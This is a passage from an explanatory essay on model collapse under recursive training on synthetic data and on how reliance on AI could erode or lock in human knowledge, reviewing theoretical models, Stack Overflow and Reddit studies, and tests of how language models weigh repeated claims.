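They tested the same policy on a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. With any share of fresh data, the pictures became better than the first generation's, and a larger share helped more. But with a high share of synthetic data, the pictures eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

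Without accumulation, fresh data have to correct the chain in every generation. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied diffusion models trained on a mixture of fresh data and the latest model's output. If f is the fresh share and errors per generation are small, an error made m generations ago has a weight of (1 − f)^(2m). Under the retention rule, each generation retains 1 − f of the previous model's deviation, and squaring the deviation doubles the exponent from m to 2m.

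A second paper, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026), finds a distortion that remains even if the models learn perfectly. Developers stop removing noise slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable. The leftover noise smooths the data a little in every generation, which affects fine structure most. The chain then settles on a mixture in which a share f of the data has gone through one round of smoothing, f × (1 − f) through two, and so on.

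| Fresh share | Artificial data after 20 generations | Weight of an error made five generations ago | Average rounds of smoothing in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Increasingly scattered | 35% | 10 |
| 50% | Moderately spread, structure preserved | 0.1% | 2 |
| 90% | Stable | Almost none | 1.1 |

Fresh data reduce the smoothing but can't eliminate it. To stop it from building up, developers would have to leave less noise in each generation than in the one before.

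### What carries over to text?

Language models that write one word after another have no leftover noise of this kind, but a low temperature also distorts every generation in the same direction. In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.8, where human text names Monday nine times as often as Tuesday, the long-run share of "Tuesday" in the models' output depends on how much fresh human text each generation receives:

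| Fresh human text | "Tuesday" in the model's output |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 6.0% |

With a small share of fresh human text, the answer doesn't disappear, but it becomes much rarer than it would be with human text alone. Whether 10 percent is enough therefore depends on whether the aim is only to keep the answer from disappearing or to keep it as common as it is in human text. The numbers for diffusion models don't apply to text models because they depend on how diffusion models generate images, but fresh data gradually corrects text models too.

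The correction can also fail completely for facts with a single right answer. Amin and colleagues study a learner that classifies examples by choosing the rule that fits most of its accumulated data. Suppose one example is so rare that the learner misses it in the first round and then guesses the wrong label. From then on, each new label for that example comes either from the learner, which repeats its mistake, or from the real world.

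If more than half of the new labels come from the model, wrong labels may stay in the majority forever. The chance of this is at least 2s − 1, where s is the model's share of new labels, so it is at least 20 percent when the share is 60 percent and at least 80 percent when the share is 90 percent. If the share is half or less, correct labels eventually become the majority. A learner that follows the majority gains nothing from correct labels until they outnumber the wrong ones, whereas an average can move toward the truth gradually.

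Amin and colleagues show that other algorithms can learn the right answer with any share of synthetic data below 100 percent. One compares each new label with the one the previous model would have produced. If the two differ, the new label must have come from the real world. This relies on real-world labels always being correct, but human writing isn't always correct.

### Can larger samples replace fresh data?

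Griffiths and Kalish's theorem that a chain of learners forgets its starting point assumes that every learner receives the same amount of data. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that a chain can preserve its first hypothesis forever, without new data from the world, if each learner receives slightly more data than the one before.

In the museum chain, Monday has a prior of 0.7, Tuesday has a prior of 0.3, and remarks are 90 percent reliable. If the first speaker knows that the museum closes on Tuesdays, Chazelle and Wang's formula gives every later learner at least a 95 percent chance of believing this when the first learner hears 31 remarks from her teacher, the tenth hears 45, the hundredth hears 60 and the thousandth hears 74. The chance that the nth learner loses the belief is then at most proportional to 1/n², so these chances have a finite sum, as the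 added errors do under accumulation.

Learners need much more data when two hypotheses predict almost the same data. If one post in 200 mentions the archive evening, a learner with the same priors needs about 128 times as many posts to preserve the belief that it exists as she needs remarks to preserve the closing day. For quantities that can take any value, such as the average length of a visit, the sample has to grow slightly faster than in proportion to the number of generations, so logarithmic growth isn't enough. This agrees with the policy of growing synthetic batches, where the error still rose when growth was exactly proportional. Roughly logarithmic growth is enough again if learners pick their teachers at random instead of always learning from the latest one.

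Training datasets have grown quickly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens to train its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third. But Chazelle and Wang's result assumes that learners pass on their beliefs without systematic distortion, such as that caused by a low temperature.

### What a checker adds

Checking synthetic data brings in information from outside the chain. Barzilai and Shamir cite three studies in which even minimal feedback about the truth substantially reduces the risk of collapse. An imperfect checker can help produce a model that is more accurate than the one that generated its training data. Suppose a model gives the right closing day for 60 percent of museums, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 87 percent are right. If the next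 model learns from these and matches their accuracy, and the checker filters its answers in the same way, 97 percent of the accepted answers will be right.

The gain occurs only if the checker is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. A program that consults the museums' own websites would do this. A second language model that has learned the same mistake might accept "Monday" more often than "Tuesday", and repeated filtering would then strengthen the error.

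When people choose which answers the next model learns from, the chain moves toward their preferences. The title of a study by Ferbach and colleagues, which Barzilai and Shamir cite, says that models trained on curated data "provably optimize human preferences". Suppose half of a model's answers about closing days are confident and half advise the visitor to check. Users see two random answers at a time, and when one is confident and the other cautious, they choose the confident one 60 percent of the time. If each model learns only from the chosen answers, the confident share rises from 50 to 89 percent in ten generations and then approaches 100 percent. If a tenth of the training data is fresh human text with the original even split, the share settles at 79 percent.

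All of this can happen even if confident answers are no more accurate. Preference ratings can improve accuracy only where people notice errors and rate those answers lower.

### When several models learn from one another

Developers train on web text written by many models, including their competitors'. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether this variety protects models from degrading. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its part. In each of ten rounds, they pooled and shuffled the models' output and divided it among the models again.

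A single model did best at first, since it had the most text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four models did best. Groups of 16 started badly and improved over time. Over more rounds, the best number of models was higher. With larger models, the single-model chain deteriorated more and having several models helped more. Using several models still helped when a tenth of each round's data was original text.

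Hodel and West suggest that different models correct one another's errors, but part of the benefit could have a simpler explanation. Each model in a group of 16 receives only a sixteenth of the text in each round, so training may change it less. The models also differed only in their training text. Commercial models differ in more ways but learn from overlapping parts of the web, so the experiment doesn't show how many independent models they are equivalent to.

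Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, ask which models in a network that learn from one another will collapse if training continues indefinitely. Collapse means that a model's error grows without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data. This happens to any model that never learns, directly or indirectly, from a stable source, which is one that never changes, such as the natural world or a model that its developer no longer updates. It also happens to any model that learns, directly or indirectly, from a model that has no stable source.

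A model can therefore learn from synthetic data alone without collapsing, if the models that produce the data stay connected to a stable source. A model can also collapse when most of its data are real. In one example, three models learn only from one another, and their errors grow without limit. A fourth model learns mainly from real data but takes a fixed share of its data from one of the three. Even if that share is small, the error it passes on grows without limit, so the fourth model collapses too.

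In another example, five models remain stable because one of them never updates and the others all learn from it. When that model starts learning from one of the others, all five collapse, including one that also receives real data.

These results apply to regression and similar statistical methods when every round uses fresh batches of data and no one checks the outcome. A developer would notice a model whose error grew without limit and stop using it. The network matters more for errors too small to notice, but the theorem doesn't quantify those.

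### What current practice shows

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately train on synthetic data, and their models have kept improving. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that developers keep their old data, continue to collect text, improve its quality and use more computing power. Experiments with pure replacement instead assume that developers delete their old data after each generation.

This rules out the claim that any training on synthetic data ruins a model. It doesn't show which protection prevents the damage, because developers combine old data, new data, filtering and larger models. We also can't tell from gains in general ability whether a model has lost rare knowledge, since it may write better programs than its predecessor but answer questions about small museums less accurately.

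Synthetic data can also do something other than replace human text. Wu and colleagues describe distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output to get a model that costs less to run. The larger model's output can be useful even without new human data, because it contains information the small model lacks. This benefit doesn't depend on repeating the process for many generations.

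### What if the human writers have learned from models?

All the theorems about fresh data assume that the fresh data describe the world correctly. If human writers have picked up a model's mistake, this assumption fails for some subjects but holds for others. For example, a visitor who writes that a café was crowded probably saw the crowd, but if she adds that the museum closes on Mondays, she may be repeating what a chatbot told her.

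Suppose models write half of the new text about a city's museums. Nearly all the human writers report the length of visits from their own experience, so about half of the text on that topic is fresh. But four out of five human writers repeat ticket prices that a model told them, so only a tenth of the text on prices is fresh. Turgeman and Tirer's result for averages implies that halving the squared error takes a little over twice as much data for the length of visits and 32 times as much for ticket prices. A developer who knows only that half of the text is human could not tell that the two topics differ.

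The threshold found by Amin and colleagues implies a similar risk for a fact with one right answer, such as a closing day. If models write a quarter of the posts that mention the day, and a third of the human writers repeat a model, then half of the posts depend on models, which is the threshold. If any more of the human writers repeat a model, an early mistake has a chance of staying in the majority forever, even though people still write three-quarters of the posts.

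Perfect detection of machine-written text would remove only the quarter of posts that models wrote. One-third of the remaining posts would still repeat the mistake, and a learner that treated them all as fresh data would move toward the mixture of beliefs that people now hold. *Strong Model Collapse* describes this situation, in which part of the data is wrong in a consistent way and collecting more of the same mixture doesn't help.

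In the networks that Wu and colleagues describe, people who never use chatbots are a source that the models can't influence. People who start learning from models are like the model that was stable until it began to learn from the others. But people can also observe the world, and as long as some do and others learn from them, a path from a stable source remains. By the theorem, errors then stay limited, though not necessarily small. Each subject needs its own path. For example, thousands of people describing the café from experience don't help a model learn its closing day if none of them mentions it.

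## Can people lose knowledge even if models do not?

Every remedy in the last section relies on somebody observing the world and reporting what is there. But a visitor who can ask a chatbot when the museum closes has less reason to read the sign on its door. Several researchers have modelled what happens when many people ask AI instead of checking for themselves. In some of these models, a society ends up knowing less even though its AI works as well as before.

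### When the cheap answer covers only the middle

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents everything there is to know as a bell curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each of 100 rounds, 25 people decide whether to learn something, and how. The method that takes more effort, comparable to research in an archive, gives a random draw from the whole curve. Using the AI takes less effort, but its draws come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out more than 40 percent of the curve.

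Public belief is a smoothed curve through the 100 most recent draws. A person's reward depends on how far her draw moves this curve toward the true one, so the reward is largest for neglected knowledge. But she can't know the reward in advance and has to estimate it from earlier rounds.

Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that public belief covers everything there is to know. From then on, even expensive research covers only this narrower range. Peterson measures the distance between public belief and the truth on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when the AI was no cheaper than research, 0.22 when it was 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when it cost half as much.

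The result depends heavily on the new generations. Without them, the tails of public belief become thinner, but the loss doesn't get worse over time. The result also depends on how much the AI leaves out. If its draws come from within two standard deviations of the mean, which leaves out only about 5 percent of the curve, the effect is minimal. People who quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable can also offset a large price difference.

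The assumption about generations seems too strong for knowledge that survives in writing. Anyone who opens an old guidebook can learn about the archive evening, whatever their generation believes. Peterson answers that surviving information is useless if nobody thinks it is worth looking up. That is plausible for one museum's archive evening, but less so for knowledge that would make its finder rich.

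### Effort that produces two kinds of knowledge

Peterson's model is about the range of what people know, while *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about the amount. The paper distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and adds a little to what medicine knows. Nearly all the benefit of that addition goes to other people, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.

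The AI in the model gives advice about the individual case. In the basic version, it adds nothing to general knowledge. The value of the doctor's effort comes from the chance that she gets both parts right:

G(X) × G(Y)

Here X is the precision of the community's general knowledge and Y is the precision of what she knows about the case. Precision is 1 divided by the typical squared error. Y is the sum of what she would know anyway, what she learns through effort, and what she gets from the AI. The function G turns precision into a probability of being right, and rises more and more slowly as precision grows.

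A more accurate AI therefore makes her effort less valuable, because Y is already high. More general knowledge makes her effort more valuable, because G(X) multiplies whatever she learns about the case. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, so if X falls to zero, nothing she learns about the patient helps.

General knowledge also goes out of date, for example when new diseases appear. In each period, people's effort adds to its precision, and then change in the world adds to its squared error. Suppose change adds 0.1. If precision is 5 and effort adds another 5, the squared error falls to 0.1, then rises to 0.2 after the change, which returns precision to 5. If the AI leads people to contribute only a fifth as much, and their effort stays at that level, precision settles at 2.7. But people with less general knowledge have less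 reason to make an effort, so precision falls further.

### When does general knowledge disappear altogether?

The model always has a steady state in which nobody makes any effort and general knowledge is zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. The AI's advice about individual cases can still be perfectly accurate in this state, but it is useless.

Whether a society drifts into this state depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. An elasticity of 4 means that effort falls by about 34 percent when the reward for a little more effort falls by 10 percent. The critical elasticity is exactly 4, which is easiest to see when general knowledge is already scarce. If its precision halves, people need only a quarter of the previous effort to maintain it at the new level. The reward for effort falls to about 71 percent of its previous value, because G(X) is roughly proportional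 to the square root of X when X is small. With an elasticity of 4, this lower reward reduces effort to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the lower precision.

| Elasticity of effort | Effort people make after precision halves | Effort needed to maintain precision | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of before | 25% | Recovers |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | Borderline |
| 6 | 12.5% | 25% | Keeps shrinking |

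Above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps much of it, and one that starts with too little loses it all. A more accurate AI raises the amount needed at the start, and beyond a certain accuracy, no starting amount is enough. The long-run level drops suddenly to zero once accuracy passes this threshold, rather than declining gradually to zero as accuracy approaches it.

Below 4, any positive amount of general knowledge leads to the same positive long-run level, so there is no trap. A more accurate AI still lowers that level, and people's welfare still peaks at a limited accuracy, given a mild assumption about what people know beforehand. If accuracy rose without limit, general knowledge would still fall toward zero. A strong response to incentives is therefore necessary for the trap and the sudden drop, but not for the decline.

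The critical elasticity of 4 depends on the assumption that people's contribution to general knowledge is proportional to their effort. If doubling the effort raised the contribution by only 41 percent, the critical elasticity would be 8. Nobody has measured the elasticity for this kind of learning, so it is unknown whether a given profession is above or below the critical value.

### Why sharing knowledge more widely helps

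Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into groups that share general knowledge only among their own members. If the groups merge, the same individual effort reaches more people. General knowledge becomes more precise, which makes effort more worthwhile, so people also work harder. Wider sharing raises welfare for any elasticity. When the elasticity is above 4, wider sharing also raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable.

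That protection grows slowly with group size. For very large groups, each tenfold increase in size raises the AI accuracy the group can tolerate by about the same amount, because the value of human effort shrinks exponentially as the AI improves. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a separate problem, the harm an AI can do when it does the pooling itself.

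The other remedy in the model is for a regulator to add noise to the AI's advice so that people keep learning. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), replying to the model in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to agree on a limit or verify it. They consider better sharing of human knowledge far more promising.

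### Does losing knowledge make people learn more or less?

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a loss of general knowledge discourages learning. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) assumes the opposite and reaches a milder conclusion. In Le's model, people need facts that sometimes change, such as closing days. They can find these out themselves, at a cost, or ask a language model for free. What they write becomes training data for the next language model.

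Suppose finding out a fact for yourself takes effort equal to 30 percent of the value of a right answer. People who find out are always right, so they end up with 70 percent of that value. People who ask the model end up, on average, with a share equal to its accuracy, so everyone prefers to ask while the model is right more than 70 percent of the time. But then fewer people write from observation, the model's answers go out of date, and its accuracy falls until it settles at 70 percent, where asking is no better than finding out. If 5 percent of facts change between models and copying is otherwise perfect, keeping accuracy at that level requires about 12 percent of the training text to come from people who found out for themselves.

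On average, people are then no better off than before the model existed. This is a version of Rogers' paradox, a result from cultural evolution research about copying. It holds strictly only if finding answers independently is equally hard for everybody. Otherwise, the people who find it hardest gain from the model. If checking an answer takes 5 percent of its value, and people find the right one themselves when it is wrong, the average payoff rises to 0.93. Le derived these results mathematically and confirmed them in simulations, but did not test them with real users.

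The two models differ in whether learning depends on general knowledge. Le's model probably fits everyday facts better. Anyone can read a museum's closing day off a sign, however little others know about museums, so bad answers from a chatbot make reading the sign more worthwhile. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues probably fits expert judgement better, because a patient's symptoms mean little to someone who doesn't know how diseases work. If that general knowledge is lost, examining the patient becomes less worthwhile.

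Le's balance also requires people to notice how often the model is wrong. The visitor who went to the museum on a Wednesday never found out that it was open on Monday, so she had no reason to stop asking the model.

### People who learn for other reasons

Acemoglu and colleagues assume a population of identical people who each live for one period and learn only for private reward. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that real populations contain several generations at once. Many older people have decades of expertise and work to pass it on. They do this for dependents and apprentices, or for their reputation, so an AI that gives good advice about individual cases doesn't remove their motive.

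Such people would supply general knowledge even when everyone else had stopped, so a state with no general knowledge would no longer be stable or even possible. Knowledge would also fall proportionally less than the effort that supplies it. In the earlier example, effort added 5 to precision in each period and kept it at 5. If everyone stopped except a few specialists who added 0.1, a fiftieth as much, precision would settle at about 0.95, nearly a fifth of its former level.

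The objection rules out total collapse but not the decline. It is also weaker over several generations, because today's experts learned as beginners by doing routine work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks makes it harder for experts to pass their know-how on to novices. If that happens, the number of future grandmothers depends on the incentives that Robbins says grandmothers can ignore.

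Professional rules can have an effect similar to that of Robbins's grandmothers. Kallel and El Louadi argue that liability, licensing and reputation keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning even when a machine answers well. They expect effort to depend much more on how well the machine answers where nobody monitors that effort and people care only about the result.

### AI that produces general knowledge

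The premise that AI adds nothing to general knowledge is the easiest to refute. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention systems that prove theorems and a program that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and AI produced more new mathematical results in 2026.

An extension of their model allows for such contributions. In it, a steady supply of AI-made knowledge has the same effect as Robbins's specialists, so the worst outcome is a low level of general knowledge instead of none. More AI-made knowledge raises that level, but more accurate advice about individual cases still lowers it. Whether people end up with more general knowledge or less depends on which of the two increases faster.

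The answer probably varies by subject. A computer can check a proof without observing the world, so an AI can produce many candidate proofs and keep the correct ones. But someone has to go and find out whether a museum has changed its closing day or whether a new treatment works in ordinary clinics.

AI can also help people share what they learn. A doctor who has solved a hard case may never write it up because writing takes too long. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant that drafts the report could increase general knowledge even if doctors put in less effort overall.

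### Are models' answers becoming narrower?

Peterson assumes that AI answers leave out the tails. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2026), Wright, Masud and colleagues tested how varied AI answers are. For each of 155 topics, they sent 200 differently worded requests to 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025. The topics included general subjects as well as people and events from 12 countries. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that meant the same thing.

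The researchers measured diversity as the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the actual set. If answers about a museum are split evenly between "Monday" and "Tuesday", the score is 2. If they are split 90 to 10, it is 1.4. The researchers adjusted for how completely each sample covered the claims a model might produce, so that a model didn't score higher just for generating more text.

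Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones in three of the four model families, all but Alibaba's Qwen. But every model scored below a simple baseline, the top 40 Google results for the topic. The search results scored 3,110 on average, 18.7 percent more than the best model, GPT-5, at 2,621. Models made more varied claims when they were given web pages to draw on, and larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. For five of eight countries, the claims about local topics matched English Wikipedia significantly better than Wikipedia in the local language.

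The trend counts against the idea that models inevitably become narrower, but the gap between the models and the search results supports Peterson's premise that the easier source covers less. Neither finding shows whether the claims are true, and a model could score higher by making up more facts. The researchers chose well-documented topics, so the study provides little evidence about knowledge as rare as that in the archive example.

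A typical user sees far less than the 200 requests produced. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) repeated the same question instead of varying it. Asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models gave only Euclid's proof, although at least 200 proofs are known. Asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6 percent of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. More deliberate prompting produced some of the missing answers, so the narrowness comes partly from what models offer by default.

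Even measuring all of the models' answers wouldn't show what people know. Someone who reads one search result may learn less than someone who asks a chatbot five questions. A user who already knows about the archive evening doesn't forget it just because a model leaves it out.

### Are people contributing less to public knowledge?

Public question sites are closer to what the economic models describe, because an answer there helps both the person who asked and everyone who reads it later. The best-studied example is Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimate that activity there fell by 25 percent relative to other websites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates that questions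 fell by 14 percent on average, with the fall reaching 28 percent by May 2023.

People might simply have stopped asking questions that added little. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that the quality of posts, judged by users' feedback, did not fall significantly, suggesting that good and bad contributions disappeared alike. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer shift toward harder questions over a longer period, drawing on more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. An AI rated the difficulty of 54,600 of them, all about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from an average of 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The fall in easier questions was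 concentrated in subjects that the site already covered well.

This is the reverse of model training, where rare items disappear first. The questions that disappeared were mostly ones a model could answer from existing text, so each would probably have added less to public knowledge than an advanced question. But these figures are shares, so if the total number of questions fell by more than 72 percent, the number of advanced questions fell too, even though their share rose.

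Advice communities on Reddit show no such decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice on topics such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. Detectors found an extra rise of only 2 to 3 percentage points in machine-written posts, too little to hide the 8.3 percent decline an earlier study reported for Reddit.

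Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Different types of Reddit community were already diverging by as much as the effects that other studies attribute to ChatGPT. For instance, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18 percent after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate before.

This is a good reason to distrust estimates without a comparison group from the same months. It doesn't show that the fall on Stack Overflow was drift, because the test with early dates covered only Reddit. According to Kallel and El Louadi, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also compared Stack Overflow with sites in regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted, which makes drift a less likely explanation. Subject matter can't fully explain the difference between the sites. Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online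 knowledge communities* (2025) describes a study that found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, and suggests that social ties among members protected them.

If a programmer doesn't post a question on Stack Overflow, that doesn't mean anyone knows less. She may have solved her problem with a chatbot and learned just as much, though the next person to search the web won't find her solution. Kallel and El Louadi call this relocation, and say that figures from a single site aren't enough to distinguish it from a real loss. If an AI developer trains a model on her conversation, later users may even get the solution from that model.

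Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring how people's effort responds to AI assistants by following teams or firms that receive them at different times, and counting what their members contribute to shared documents and public sites. Such a study would show whether people with an assistant share less, but researchers would have to test them without the assistant to find out whether they also know less.

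## When can a shared false belief become permanent?

Lock-in occurs when contrary evidence no longer dislodges the belief that dominates a population. It is harder to undo than a failure to check, because a society that has stopped checking can start again and discover its mistakes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem about when lock-in happens. In it, a population can settle on a wrong answer even though everyone keeps observing the world and their observations are right on average.

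### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Ana times her visits to the museum and tells a chatbot that they take about two hours. The developer trains the next version on what users say. When Ana later asks how long a visit takes, the answer depends partly on her own report, but she treats it as a second opinion and becomes more confident, so she has counted the evidence from her visits twice. If she tells the chatbot how sure she is, and the developer trains the next version on that too, the same evidence is counted a third time.

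In the theorem, N agents estimate the same number. One is an AI and the other N − 1 are its users. Precision again measures how certain a belief is, and the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up. In every round, each agent makes one new observation and then combines its evidence as follows:

- A user's precision = all her own observations so far + w × the AI's last precision
- The AI's precision = all its own observations so far + v × the sum of the users' last precisions

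The trust weights v and w set how much of another agent's stated precision a listener accepts. With a weight of 1, the listener accepts all of it, and with a weight of 0.1, the listener accepts a tenth.

When a user reports one unit of precision, the AI keeps a fraction v of it and passes that on to N − 1 users, who each keep a fraction w of what they hear. Together, those users now hold (N − 1) × v × w units. The threshold is 1, because the echo fades with each trip around the loop if this total is less than 1 and grows if it is more.

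With 100 users and one AI, N − 1 is 100. If both trust weights are 0.09, each trip multiplies the echo by 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. If both are 0.11, the factor is 1.21. A trip takes two rounds, so the echo shrinks by about 10 percent per round in the first case and grows by about 10 percent per round in the second. The table shows how much of a user's precision comes directly from her own observations if every observation has a precision of 1.

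| Rounds | Trust of 0.09 | Trust of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 23% |
| 20 | 28% | 8% |
| 50 | 21% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 19% | 0.01% |

### Why new observations stop mattering

Each observation adds the same small amount to a user's precision, so her own evidence grows linearly, but above the threshold the echo grows exponentially. After 100 rounds with a trust of 0.11, a user is as confident as if she had more than 800,000 independent observations, although the whole group has made only 10,100. At that level of confidence, one more timed visit hardly changes her belief.

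Double counting doesn't always cause overconfidence. At a trust of 0.09, she is as confident as if she had seen about 520 observations, and her estimate is more accurate than she thinks. She still counts some evidence twice, but she discounts other people's evidence so heavily that she ends up too cautious.

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if (N − 1) × v × w is at most 1, and that the probability of convergence is zero if it is above 1. But any difference from the truth, however small, counts as false in this theorem. In the example with a trust of 0.11, the final estimate is about as accurate as the average of 1,200 independent observations. If single visits vary by about 30 minutes, the group settles permanently on an answer that is typically wrong by less than a minute.

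Lock-in is harmful when the early observations share a bias or when the world changes later. If the museum opens a new wing after round 100 and visits become an hour longer, the users' shared estimate will barely change.

The belief is also permanent only if trust stays high. If both trust weights fall from 0.11 to 0.09 after round 100, then by the same equations the old echo shrinks by 10 percent per round and makes up less than half of a user's precision after about 65 more rounds. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to slowly changing trust, but only if it stays above the threshold.

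### Does nobody discount repeated evidence?

The users in the theorem discount what the AI tells them at a constant rate. No user works out which part of the answer came from her own earlier reports and subtracts it.

How much a careful listener should discount the reports depends on how closely their errors are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for errors that follow a bell curve. If the errors of k reports have a correlation of r, the reports carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 reports carry as much information as about nine independent ones.

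Language models differ widely in how they handle repeated claims. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. Each model saw one news report, three identical reports from different outlets, or the same three reports with a note that they were reprints of one story.

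| Model | Accepted after one report | After three copies | After three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, even when a note stated that the reports shared a source. Copies had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it accepted none of the claims when told that the reports shared a source. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording, and still accepted 36 percent when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. People who repeat a chatbot's claim usually put it in their own words, so the reworded reports resemble the loop between people and chatbots more closely than the copies do.

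Newer models can follow an instruction to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this in 744 cases where reports from the same source had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all of them, and their answers got worse because they ignored useful evidence. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse in those cases, but it improved them when the reports were exact copies.

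Even clear labels don't always prevent double counting. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on such tasks. After eight relays of old evidence, the models still shifted by about as much as a move from 50 to 73 percent, until special training removed most of the effect. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources.

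The premise is therefore too strong for capable models that know where reports came from. It is more plausible for text on the open web, where Ana's post doesn't mention that she asked a chatbot. People may adjust in the opposite direction, since participants in Glickman and Sharot's study gave answers more weight when they believed an AI had produced them.

### Does trust stay the same as the group grows?

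The threshold depends on the number of users, so with fixed trust weights any large enough group crosses it. With a billion users, trust weights of 0.00004 would be enough. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. In their example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

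How the AI combines its users' beliefs matters even more. If it averages their precisions instead of adding them, v is 1 / (N − 1), and the number of users cancels out. Lock-in then requires w to be more than 1, however large the group is, which means that users would have to treat the AI's answers as more reliable than the AI indicates.

Neither version clearly fits a language model. A model that sees the same claim in a million posts becomes more likely to repeat it, which resembles adding. But an answer such as "about two hours" sounds much the same whether it rests on ten posts or a million, so users can't learn the exact precision that the theorem assumes they receive. Passing on how plausible each hypothesis was helped knowledge accumulate in Beppu and Griffiths's experiments, but it does harm in the theorem because the evidence returns to the people it came from.

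The theorem also leaves out observations that can settle a question on their own. Every observation in it is equally noisy and only adjusts an average. But someone who walks into the museum on a Monday learns that it is open, even if a million posts say it is closed.

### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano played the roles of 100 people and an authority they consulted. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, including one about whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw the group's beliefs and gave each person a statement, and each person then updated their belief. A larger model scored each belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

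On all four topics, the beliefs became much less varied and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. Beliefs about whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring began around two separate positions and had converged near 0.9 after 200 rounds. Some simulated people switched sides, and others moved to more hedged statements. The researchers report that the convergence held across eight runs.

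The prompts probably produced some of this. They described the authority to the simulated people as an expert and required them to state a belief in fewer than ten words, take an "unambiguous stance", and not call the issue complex. They also required the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, so statements could disappear by chance even if nobody became more confident.

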